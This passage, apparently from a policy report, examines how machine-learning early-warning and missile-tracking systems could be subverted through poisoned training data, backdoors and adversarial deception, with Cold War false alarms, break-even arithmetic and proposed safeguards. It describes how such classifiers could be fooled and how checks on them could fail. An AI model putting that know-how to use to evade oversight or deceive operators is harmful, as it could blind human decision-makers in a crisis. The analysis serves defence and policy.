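Schneider and her colleagues saw little sign in their wargame that a vulnerability pushed players toward using nuclear weapons. Among players whose team had a vulnerability but no exploit, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. No team's plan gave fear of the vulnerability as a reason to use them. Gartzke and Lindsay also think a state that discovers such a weakness might compromise, because it now knows its position is worse than it thought.

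This reassurance may not extend to early warning. The vulnerable players thought their own weapons might not launch, which is a good reason to avoid a nuclear war. A state with a subverted warning system would still have working missiles but might not see an attack in time to save them, so it would have more reason to fire early than the players did.

**Delegation and automation.** Leaders could also try to ensure their forces would retaliate without them. One vulnerable team in the wargame gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on its command system, and planned to tell the neighbour it had done so. Others proposed automatic retaliation. These plans might deter a hidden strike, but they would also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

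During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not contact the leadership, it would authorize an official in a protected bunker to launch. An attacker could not have disabled it by fooling missile-warning software alone, because it relied on detecting explosions. Horowitz notes that accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

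Horowitz expects states to take more dangerous risks with AI when they are less confident that they could retaliate after an attack. Fear of subversion could therefore lead a state to automate more of its nuclear forces, even though the fear came from software. The military's wish to stay in control would work against this.

A suspicious state could also dismiss a real attack. If officers knew that someone had tampered with their data, they might treat a correct alarm as another trick. An attacker might then benefit from their doubt even if it could not make the software miss a missile. Players in the Institute for Security and Technology's tabletop exercise had similar doubts about their data.

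Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the wargame study, thinks cyberattacks that undermine trust in data carry the greatest risk of escalation. She argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) that a modern warning network has so many sensors that disabling one does little harm, and that attacks on a processing centre's power or equipment would probably have only brief effects. False data could do more damage. Operators often don't understand the algorithms that combine the data, so a small manipulation could make them distrust everything the system reports.

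She worries most about accidental nuclear use, which could happen if a state that feared cyberattacks put its weapons on alert and delegated authority to use them. Bad or doubtful data would then reach people who had the power to launch and little time to decide. She thinks a deliberate first strike is more likely when an attacker is sure it can cause widespread, lasting damage. An attacker might be sure of this if the network depends on a few central hubs. The ground system that the Space Force is building to process its sensor data centrally could be such a hub.

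Schneider bases this ranking on the structure of networks and on earlier research, not on an experiment comparing types of attack. She acknowledges that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms. The ranking is plausible, but it depends on that caution weakening once forces are on alert.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how two sides that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. He imagined a householder with a gun who goes downstairs and finds an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear.

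Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, applied a similar concern to nuclear command. Schneider and colleagues quote his 1987 warning that the superpowers could become so afraid of their command systems' vulnerability that they would seriously consider striking first.

The break-even calculation shows how this could happen with warning software, even if the software had no flaw. Suppose state A is 80 per cent confident that it could blind state B and carry out a successful strike, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that B will attack. A would need 94 per cent confidence to strike, so it waits. B then hears a rumour that its warning software is compromised and puts its missiles on alert. A sees the preparations and raises its estimate of that chance to 25 per cent. It now needs only 74 per cent confidence, and it already has 80. B can work this out too, which gives it another reason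 to fire first.

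## Could the same weakness cause false alarms or protect hidden missiles?

An attacker who can make warning software ignore real missiles might also be able to make it report missiles that don't exist. A false report would not help the attacker escape retaliation, but it could start a war between two other countries. The same methods might also work on the software a country uses to hunt for its rival's mobile missiles. If the rival could fool that software, its second-strike force would be safer and it would have less reason to fire early.

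### False alarms of the Cold War

The best-known nuclear false alarms were accidents, and none involved machine learning, but they show what a false attack looks like to the people on duty and what made those people doubt it.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that handles missile warning, showed a large Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, along with the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the defence secretary was on board.

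The attack was a simulation that had somehow reached the live system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the error to a technician who mistakenly loaded a tape for training staff. The National Security Archive says that software for testing NORAD's computers was simulating an attack, and that the data "inexplicably" moved to the regular display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

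The simulation looked realistic, but the satellites and radars had detected nothing. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data did not confirm the attack.

Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, described how one such warning nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, woke at three in the morning to a call from his military assistant, William Odom, who told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski waited for confirmation and heard in a second call that the number was 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to ring President Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

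The National Security Archive places these calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits 1979, but the figure of 2,200 looks more like the errors of June 1980, when a NORAD computer garbled its routine messages about missile launches. The messages normally gave the number of missiles as 000, but the computer changed some of the zeros to 2s, so the messages showed first 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines.

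Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Commanders went no further because the warning sensors showed nothing unusual. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began with the satellites, which reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and didn't trust the new system. Ground radars detected nothing. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds registered on the satellites' sensors as rocket exhaust.

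Geist and Lohn mention the 1983 alarm in arguing that AI could make early warning more reliable. A well-trained classifier might have rejected the reflections but accepted the 1979 simulation. A realistic exercise could look exactly like the examples labelled "attack" to a model trained on simulated attacks.

Petrov's main reason for doubt came from what he knew about how a country would start a nuclear war, which was also unavailable to software that receives only infrared data. Agahi similarly argues that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat.

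Brown told Carter that false alerts might happen again but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible step. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the same errors might have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension.

### What a convincing false attack would need

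In 1979, 1980 and 1983, people recognized false alarms by comparing them with another source. A deliberate fake would have to pass the same check. The satellites would need to show launches from plausible places, and a few minutes later the radars would need to show the same missiles on matching paths. If an intruder changed only the display, a telephone call to a radar station could expose the fraud.

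How much the second sensor helps depends on the rule for combining the two. Suppose an adversary has a 20 per cent chance of fooling the satellite software and an independent 5 per cent chance of fooling the radar software. For simplicity, assume these chances are the same for faking missiles and hiding them.

| Rule for declaring an attack | Chance of creating a false attack | Chance of hiding a real one |
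|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must report it | 1% | 24% |
| Either sensor is enough | 24% | 1% |

Requiring both sensors to agree protects well against a false attack, but it helps an adversary hide a real one, because fooling either sensor is enough. Officers use their judgement as well as rules, so the trade-off is less stark in practice.

A fake may also succeed during the about six minutes between the warning teams' first report and the first radar evidence. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast would leave even less time. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes another false alarm, in which Odom heard that a submarine off Oregon had launched a missile. He told Brzezinski that the report had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

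Even a false alarm lasting a few minutes could do harm, because forces may respond before it is corrected. If one country's bombers start their engines or take off, all of its rival's sensors may show genuine preparations for war. After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could set off a "chain reaction" on the Soviet side. An unnamed official would not rule it out and hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already complained to Carter about the 1979 alarm, calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger".

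### Why a third party might want a war

A country would be foolish to fake its own missile attack on a rival's screens, since the rival might fire back. A third party could have more to gain. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) uses the term "catalytic nuclear war" for a nuclear war between two countries that a third party provokes. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction and comes out unchanged. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

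The third party might hope that two stronger rivals would destroy each other, or that a powerful ally would join a war it had tried to avoid. Terrorists might want the destruction itself, and none of these actors would need a nuclear weapon.

Johnson gives an example from 2016, when a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded with a veiled nuclear threat on Twitter, reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious. The article provoked the minister's threat without anyone tampering with a warning system.

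Johnson thinks that less sophisticated groups probably couldn't attack early-warning satellites and radars today, but that AI will reduce the skill required. AISI's hacking tests support the general trend.

A third party could also make leaders expect an attack without tampering with the sensors. In *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, Johnson and Krabill (2020) imagine that State A hires hackers to fake a recording of State B's commanders planning a strike on State C. The hackers leak the recording into State C's AI-assisted intelligence system. State C escalates, and State B retaliates.

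This kind of deception could make an ordinary false alarm much more dangerous by removing the kind of doubt that helped Petrov. Suppose a particular warning is 1,000 times as likely during a real attack as at other times. If leaders previously thought the chance of an attack that night was one in a million, the warning should raise it to only about 0.1 per cent. If a forged recording had already convinced them that the chance was one in a hundred, the same warning would raise it to about 91 per cent.

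Provoking a war in this way would still be extremely difficult. The third party would have to hide its involvement from two powerful intelligence services, keep the deception going until someone fired, and escape the consequences of a nuclear war. Johnson notes that no catalytic nuclear war has ever happened. In 2020, Johnson and Krabill described AI's effect on nuclear security as "largely theoretical".

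### Warnings from officials in 2026

In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that simple AI tools were making military and civilian leaders less confident in digital information. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports that he told a conference that his own staff had played tricks on him with AI, and that outsiders probably couldn't have spotted the fakes. He also said the government was working to protect its data from the attacks he expected AI agents to make.

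A military counterintelligence official told Defense One that "AI has made deception scalable" and that every source of information would become increasingly suspect. Neither official was talking about missile warning. Their comments apply more to the intelligence reports, recordings and messages that leaders might use to decide whether a warning makes sense.

Bradley's organisation had already produced an example with no adversary involved. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the analyst behind that spring's false report about a Chinese ship worked for Special Operations Command.

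It may also be hard to know whom to blame, which would suit a third party trying to start a war. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts whose dialogue helps inform official talks warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible.

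### How hard it is to hit a mobile launcher

Russia and China put many of their missiles on trucks because a rival can't destroy a launcher it can't find. People have long hoped to use AI to find these launchers. Geist and Lohn describe a late-1980s American project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, that was meant to turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile missiles with B-2 bombers.

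Finding a launcher isn't enough to destroy it, because it can move while the weapon is in flight. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher could be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes, an area of about 140 square kilometres. After three minutes, the area would be only about 13 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would limit where the launcher could go, but better image recognition would not stop it from moving.

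RAND built a model of this problem that includes the limits of sensors and image processing, the speed of the weapons and the area each can destroy. Geist and Lohn report how many warheads it would take to cover one launcher:

| Weapon | Number needed for one launcher |
|---|---|
| 475-kiloton W88 warhead on a submarine missile, with a ten-minute flight | 3 |
| 100-kiloton W76 warhead | 5 |
| Accurate nuclear cruise missile fired from nearby | 1 or 2 |

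Covering 100 launchers would therefore take 300 W88 warheads, even if the attacker knew every launcher's location when it fired. An attacker with weapons only a few minutes away might be able to use conventional explosives, which would make the threat more believable. But it would have to move those weapons close to its rival's territory, and the rival would probably notice.

Geist and Lohn think the most dangerous tracker might be one that works "just well enough to feed uncertainty". Its owner could overestimate it and attack. Weapons close enough to hit mobile launchers would make this worse, because the attacker would feel pressure to use opportunities that last only minutes.

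### Whether launchers could stay hidden

Participants at RAND's second workshop disagreed over whether AI could track mobile launchers or whether the launchers' owners could keep them hidden by fooling it. At the third workshop, participants suggested attacking the tracker's sensors and communications instead of fooling its AI.

The experiments on thermal cameras are some evidence that launchers could stay hidden, but attacks on commercial cars usually failed. A country hiding launchers would also not see the tracker's output. A decoy that looked right in a photograph might look wrong in infrared or on radar, just as a false missile attack might fail to match across sensors.

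Hiding launchers is still much easier than hiding a first strike, because the owner doesn't need to hide all of them. If each of 50 launchers had an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping the tracker, five would escape on average, and the chance of at least one escaping would be 99.5 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to the country that owns the tracker. Even a system that found each launcher 99 per cent of the time would find all 50 only about 60 per cent of the time, if each detection were independent. A leader who would attack in peacetime only with 99 per cent confidence that no missile would survive would therefore wait. But the detections might not be independent. If all the launchers relied on one type of camouflage and the tracker learned to detect launchers despite it, the country hiding them could lose them all.

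Movement also helps hide a launcher. A car's software can keep a road sign's position in memory because the sign doesn't move, but if a tracker loses a launcher for an hour and the launcher keeps moving at 40 kilometres an hour, the tracker has to search a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres.

Decoys would increase the number of targets. If each of 100 launchers had four decoys that the tracker couldn't tell from a real launcher, an attacker would need 1,500 W88 warheads to cover them all, up from 300.

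In his 2023 book, Geist argued that deception can outpace AI, since the side that hides can use AI too. It could, for example, plan decoy movements or test camouflage on its own detectors. Large numbers of cheap sensors would make hiding harder by leaving fewer gaps in which a launcher could disappear. No public test has pitted a military tracker against a country determined to deceive it, so Geist's conclusion remains a forecast.

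### China's fear of American AI

Chinese military researchers do not seem to share Geist's confidence. In November 2026 Chris Buckley of the *New York Times* reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found fears that American AI could help detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster (summarised in Stanciuc 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). According to Noude (2026, *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*), some of the researchers doubt whether China's arsenal would survive an American strike guided by AI.

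Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could shorten American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. A launcher would then have less time to move after the Americans found it, but the missiles' flight time would stay the same. In RAND's example, the launcher would still have ten minutes to get away.

The Jamestown Foundation describes a related concern among Chinese analysts that AI-assisted hacking could make China's nuclear forces more vulnerable. Camouflage and decoys would not protect against such hacking.

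These studies are evidence of what Chinese researchers fear, not of what American AI can do, but those fears could still affect China's launch decisions. Stanciuc reports that China has spread out its forces to protect them, built about 320 silos and test-launched a long-range submarine missile in July. China's leaders can wait before launching if they trust their mobile launchers to stay hidden. If they lose that trust, they may depend more on launching before an attack arrives, which would leave China more exposed both to false alarms and to a hidden strike.

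### When subversion steadies deterrence

The effect depends on whose AI an adversary fools, what that AI does and what the other side knows. The table covers only cases where the deception works.

| AI under attack | If the other side doesn't know | If the other side knows or suspects |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's early warning, made to miss an attack | Unsettling, because the attacker may expect to escape retaliation | Still unsettling, because the rival may act on weaker evidence until it fixes the flaw |
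| A country's early warning, made by a third party to show an attack | Very dangerous, because the country may retaliate against an innocent rival | Calmer, if the country recognises the deception in time |
| A rival's missile tracker, made to lose launchers | Partly steadying, because the launchers' owner feels safer but the rival may still trust its tracker | More steadying, because the rival also doubts that it could destroy the launchers |

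A country that hides its launchers therefore wants its rival to know that the tracker is unreliable, but not how to fix it. Decoys suit this purpose because the country can show that it has hundreds of convincing ones without revealing which launchers are real. A secret pattern that fools one version of the tracker is less useful for deterrence, since revealing it would help the rival correct the software.

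If the rival quietly makes that correction, the launchers' owner might keep them in the open, trusting camouflage that no longer works, while the rival gains confidence in a first strike. The owner could reduce this risk by using several methods at once and continuing to move the launchers.

Good tracking can also be reassuring. Geist and Lohn point out that if countries had less chance to prepare an attack in secret, surprise threats would be less believable. A rival that can see most launchers parked at their bases has some evidence that their owner isn't preparing for war. If the rival loses track of them during a crisis, it can't easily tell whether the owner is protecting them or getting ready to fire.

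## What would make a subverted warning system less dangerous?

Nobody knows how to make a learned system immune to attack, but a state can make a hidden strike less attractive. It can run its warning centres so that a model's mistake doesn't hide missiles from the crew, and it can base its weapons so that an attacker gains little by hiding the launch. Governments have also made promises about human control of nuclear weapons, but several of those promises cover the order to fire and not the software that detects missiles.

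### Keeping rejected tracks in view

One simple safeguard is to let a model sort sensor tracks but never delete them. The software would list likely missiles first and likely false tracks last, and the crew could open any track. This weakens the third link in Geist and Lohn's argument, because recognising an attack would no longer depend on the model alone.

Wehsener and colleagues report that technical experts in the Institute for Security and Technology's tabletop exercise also preferred to treat an AI's output as an idea that someone still has to verify. If the system deletes a track instead of ranking it in a list, the crew has nothing to verify.

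*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) includes a fictional scene set in 2028. A sergeant who normally checks each alarm against the raw sensor data can no longer do so, because new machine-learning tools have made the data inaccessible. He has less than two minutes to report. The paper also explains that operators might trust such a system too much because attacks are so rare that the software is nearly always right when it reports none. A program that reported "no attack" whatever the sensors detected would so far have a perfect record on nuclear missile attacks against the United States.

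The False Track Reduction software was meant to save the crew time. Keeping every track would undo that saving if the crew had to check the whole list. If they didn't have to, they might never look at the tracks at the bottom.

A compromise would be to send the crew a random sample of the rejected tracks, mixed in with the others. On the Space Force's figures, the software would reject about 5,200 tracks a month, so a 5 per cent sample would add 260, or about nine a day. If the software rejected n real missiles, the chance that none of them would be in the sample is

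0.95ⁿ

The chance that the sample misses every missile is about one in five million for an attack of 300 missiles, but 60 per cent for an attack of ten, so sampling protects much better against a large attack than a small one. Sampling works even if every missile has the feature that triggers the flaw, because the attacker can't influence which tracks the crew receives. It would fail if the person looking at the track made the same mistake as the model, or if earlier software had never created the track.

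### Older rules and separate sensors

A warning centre could also run a rule-based detector alongside the model. One rule might alert the crew to any hot object that climbs steadily for a minute, regardless of the model's output. Such a rule has no training data to poison. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of fooling the model and an independent 10 per cent chance of evading the rules, the chance of doing both would be 5 per cent.

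The rules would have their own blind spots and would bring back some of the false tracks the model had removed. A rule loose enough to return a tenth of them would add about 520 a month. The state would also have to pay for two systems. That expense is easiest to justify in a model's early years, since Geist and Lohn report that workshop participants thought the riskiest period comes immediately after AI makes a new capability possible. Disagreements between the model and the rules would show engineers where to look for faults.

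The Space Force faces a similar choice about whether to combine satellite and radar data. If crews see the two separately first, one flaw can't suppress both. But crews would then have to match satellite detections with radar tracks themselves, within minutes, and the Space Force wants FORGE to combine the data partly to spare them this work. It could keep most of the benefit by adding the combined picture as an extra display and letting either sensor alert the crew by itself. This would cause more false alarms, including deliberate ones.

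### Testing by people who want the system to fail

Geist and Lohn wanted any AI involved in nuclear decisions to be tested rigorously, including by people trying to defeat it. They accepted that such testing cannot be fully effective, because no military system's testers can imagine every attack an enemy might invent.

A technical participant in the tabletop exercise similarly said that no set of verification tools will ever be enough to certify an AI as safe. Wehsener and colleagues therefore call for more red teams, groups that attack their own side's systems to find the flaws first. Such a team could look for a weakness that Falcone and colleagues describe, in which a model trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles might misjudge a new North Korean one. Testers could remove every example of one missile type from the training data and see whether the model still detected it.

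Hostile testing addresses the first link by making the system harder to subvert. It also produces a list of the system's flaws, which a spy could steal before engineers fix them. Secret tests do nothing about the fourth link, because a rival that doesn't know about them may still believe it can hide a strike. Sharing test methods could make both sides' systems more reliable, but players in the exercise pointed out that a state sharing too much would help its adversary improve its own system.

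The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that several US agencies, including Strategic Command and the research agency DARPA, develop the framework together. It expects AI to appear first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. Shanahan cautions that no model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that exercises with people are crucial but not enough. He sees a strong case for the precautionary principle, which means holding back when a mistake could be catastrophic, even without proof of danger. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that AI's risks will lead leaders, on their own, to be more careful about using algorithms in early warning.

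### Protecting training data and updates

If a state suspects that someone has poisoned its data, it could go back to the last dataset it trusts. Some players in the tabletop exercise suggested this, though others wondered whether it was technically possible. To do so, the state would have to know when the tampering began. If an intruder had been adding false examples for eighteen months, every backup from that period would contain some of them. Keeping dated copies of the data and the model weights where nobody can alter them would at least let investigators compare earlier versions with later ones.

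A warning centre could also run each new version of the software alongside the current one for several weeks and have people examine any differences between their outputs. This would catch accidental faults and crude tampering. It wouldn't catch a backdoor unless the trigger happened to appear during the trial.

Delaying updates leaves known weaknesses in service for longer. A state that wanted frequent updates but feared an intruder at a supplier could buy from two suppliers, each with its own data and model, so that an intruder would have to corrupt both.

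### Sharing the algorithm with the adversary

Geist and Lohn also discussed an idea they called "highly optimistic", in which a state might give its adversary a copy of the AI that advises its leaders on escalation. The adversary could then see in advance which actions would bring a dangerous response, and would be much less likely to cross a line by mistake. But they saw obvious risks, because the adversary could push its provocations right up to the threshold or use its copy to work out how to subvert the original.

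To address the risk of subversion, they proposed that a state shouldn't use such an AI unless it would stay secure even in an enemy's hands. They took this standard from the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued that a cipher should be safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The comparison is weak because an ordinary classifier has no key that its users can keep secret and easily change. An enemy with the weights needs nothing else to search for inputs that the model misjudges.

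The proposal was for an AI that gives advice. Publishing a model that detects missiles would be far more dangerous, because even the best defended image classifiers still fail under attack. Attackers would also no longer have to practise on a substitute, which is one of their main problems, and that would strengthen the fourth link. It is still sensible to design the model as though the enemy already had it, because the enemy might one day obtain it.

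Wehsener and colleagues mention a less drastic option, zero-knowledge review, which uses cryptography to let one party prove something about a program without revealing the program. A state might prove that its model recognised 99 per cent of the launches in an agreed test. It would still have to convince its rival that the same model was running in the warning centre, and the test would include only attacks that the two sides had thought of.

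A government would be safer revealing how its warning centre works and keeping the model secret. It could announce that its software can't delete tracks and that radar crews have their own display. An attacker would learn that fooling the model isn't enough to hide a strike, but little about how to fool it. A rival leader might not believe the announcement, but a careful one would have to be almost certain it was false before relying on a hidden strike.

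### Giving up launch on warning

A rival would have little reason to blind the warning system of a country that planned to ride out an attack. In the retaliation model, w would already be zero, so fooling the software couldn't reduce it. Such a plan would break the fifth link, at least if the attacker knew about the plan and believed it.

According to Falcone and colleagues, the United States adopted its launch-under-attack posture in 1979 because officials feared that a surprise Soviet strike on missile silos and command posts would leave the country unable to retaliate. Supporters argue that the posture deters attacks because an attacker has to expect that the silos will be empty when its warheads arrive. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that the need for assured retaliation pushes governments toward this posture. In the retaliation model, giving it up would reduce American retaliation from an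 average of 687 warheads to 363, the same loss that a successful hidden strike would cause.

The size of that loss depends on how many silo missiles would survive. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo missiles would probably survive. The model assumes that only a tenth of the 400 warheads would. If half survived, the United States could retaliate with 523 warheads without any warning, and blinding the system would spare the attacker 180 warheads on average instead of 324.

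A country that keeps all its weapons in silos would have to move some of them before it could safely make the same change. The invented state with 100 silo warheads could put 50 on submarines and keep half of those at sea. Its retaliation after a hidden strike would rise from 10 warheads to 30. But its retaliation with working warning would fall from 91 to about 70, because the submarines in port couldn't escape. Submarines and mobile launchers are also expensive, and they take years to build, so this is the slowest of the remedies.

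Falcone and colleagues support a middle course called "decide under attack", proposed by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once led NORAD. After a warning, the president could order an attack to be carried out only after a delay, and cancel it if the warning proved false. If the warning was real and the president died or lost contact, the surviving forces would still have a valid order.

Letting the president order a delayed response that can be cancelled would be a strong safeguard against false alarms, because leaders could wait for more sensor data or for the first explosions. Falcone and colleagues argue that it would also discourage an attacker from confusing the warning system during a real strike, since a doubtful president could still order a delayed response. But it does little against a strike that the system misses, because a president who receives no warning has no reason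 to give the order. They also concede that an adversary might fake signs of an attack in several systems at once and then cut communications to stop the president from cancelling. They think the delay and other means of communication would make this difficult.

The United States has only partly moved away from launching under attack. In 2013 the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of this option in its plans, but to keep the ability to use it. An attacker therefore can't be sure whether the United States would launch. Falcone and colleagues object that the option does harm merely by existing, because a president who has it will feel pressure to use it before time runs out. A promise to give it up would also be hard to verify while the missiles stayed ready to fire, so some of the deterrent effect would remain, along with some of the rival's fear of a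 hasty launch.

### Promises of human control

Governments have mostly responded to AI in nuclear command by promising that people will stay in control. In its defence authorisation act for 2025, the US Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions.

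These promises keep a person in charge of the launch order, but they don't prevent a hidden strike, because software can still determine what that person sees. If warning software classified every incoming missile as a false alarm, the president would still control the launch decision, but nobody would know that a decision was needed.

Some commitments go further. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control* (1 December 2025) quotes two of them in its preamble. The table compares their wording with that of the American law and the resolution.

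| Commitment | What people must control | Does it reach software that sorts missile tracks? |
|---|---|---|
| US defence act for 2025 | Carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| China and the United States, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| France and Britain | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Probably, because a warning informs the decision |
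| UN resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI | Yes, if early warning counts as part of these systems |

The word "informing" makes the French and British policy much broader than the Chinese and American statement. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States used almost the same wording as France and Britain. But France and Britain have no land-based missiles, so they have the least to lose if their warning systems miss an attack.

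The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, Mennesson and Harjani note that no nuclear-armed state voted for it. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves first. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits, and China abstained for similar reasons. Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover more of the risks.

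The objection about benefits has some merit, because better software could make missed launches rarer. But the resolution wouldn't stop a state from using such software. It calls for human control and oversight, and it isn't legally binding.

Vagueness is a bigger problem. Mennesson and Harjani note that governments still have to settle what human control means and what counts as oversight. A warning centre could claim human oversight because an officer reads every track on the screen, even if software has already removed four-fifths of the tracks. A useful rule would have to be more specific. It might bar software from discarding a possible launch unless a person can still see it.

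*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024. The US delegation said the text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* describes the nuclear resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

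That divide was just as clear in 2026. In October the UN announced a new initiative on the military uses of AI. On 4 December, the 75 countries committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). At a forum before the conference, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto said that governments will have to follow the behaviour of complex technical systems as well as interpret other countries' intentions (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). His point applies to warning software more directly than a promise about the launch order does.

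### Promises not to interfere

Nuclear states could also promise to stay out of one another's warning and command systems. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, proposed in 2014 that the United States, Russia and China agree not to hack nuclear command systems. In a 1971 agreement that deals with part of the problem, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately if they found signs of interference with their missile-warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war.

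Such a promise wouldn't restrain a government that had decided to start a nuclear war. It also wouldn't stop an attacker from designing a launch to fool the software, because that requires no break-in. A state can check compliance only by finding the intruder, which it may never do.

Governments could prevent some misunderstandings by ordering their hackers to stay out of each other's warning networks. A spy who enters a network to learn how it works may look exactly like a saboteur preparing a first strike, so governments that gave this order would have fewer intrusions to explain in a crisis. They would lose some intelligence, and each would have to trust that the other had given the same order.

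Communication links could help when that trust fails. Wehsener and colleagues recommend confidence-building measures that include hotlines, shared safety standards, training for officials and limits on AI in certain weapons. A government that found tampering could ask its rival about it before putting forces on alert. The rival might lie, but if a third party had done the tampering, the call could keep the two countries from blaming each other.
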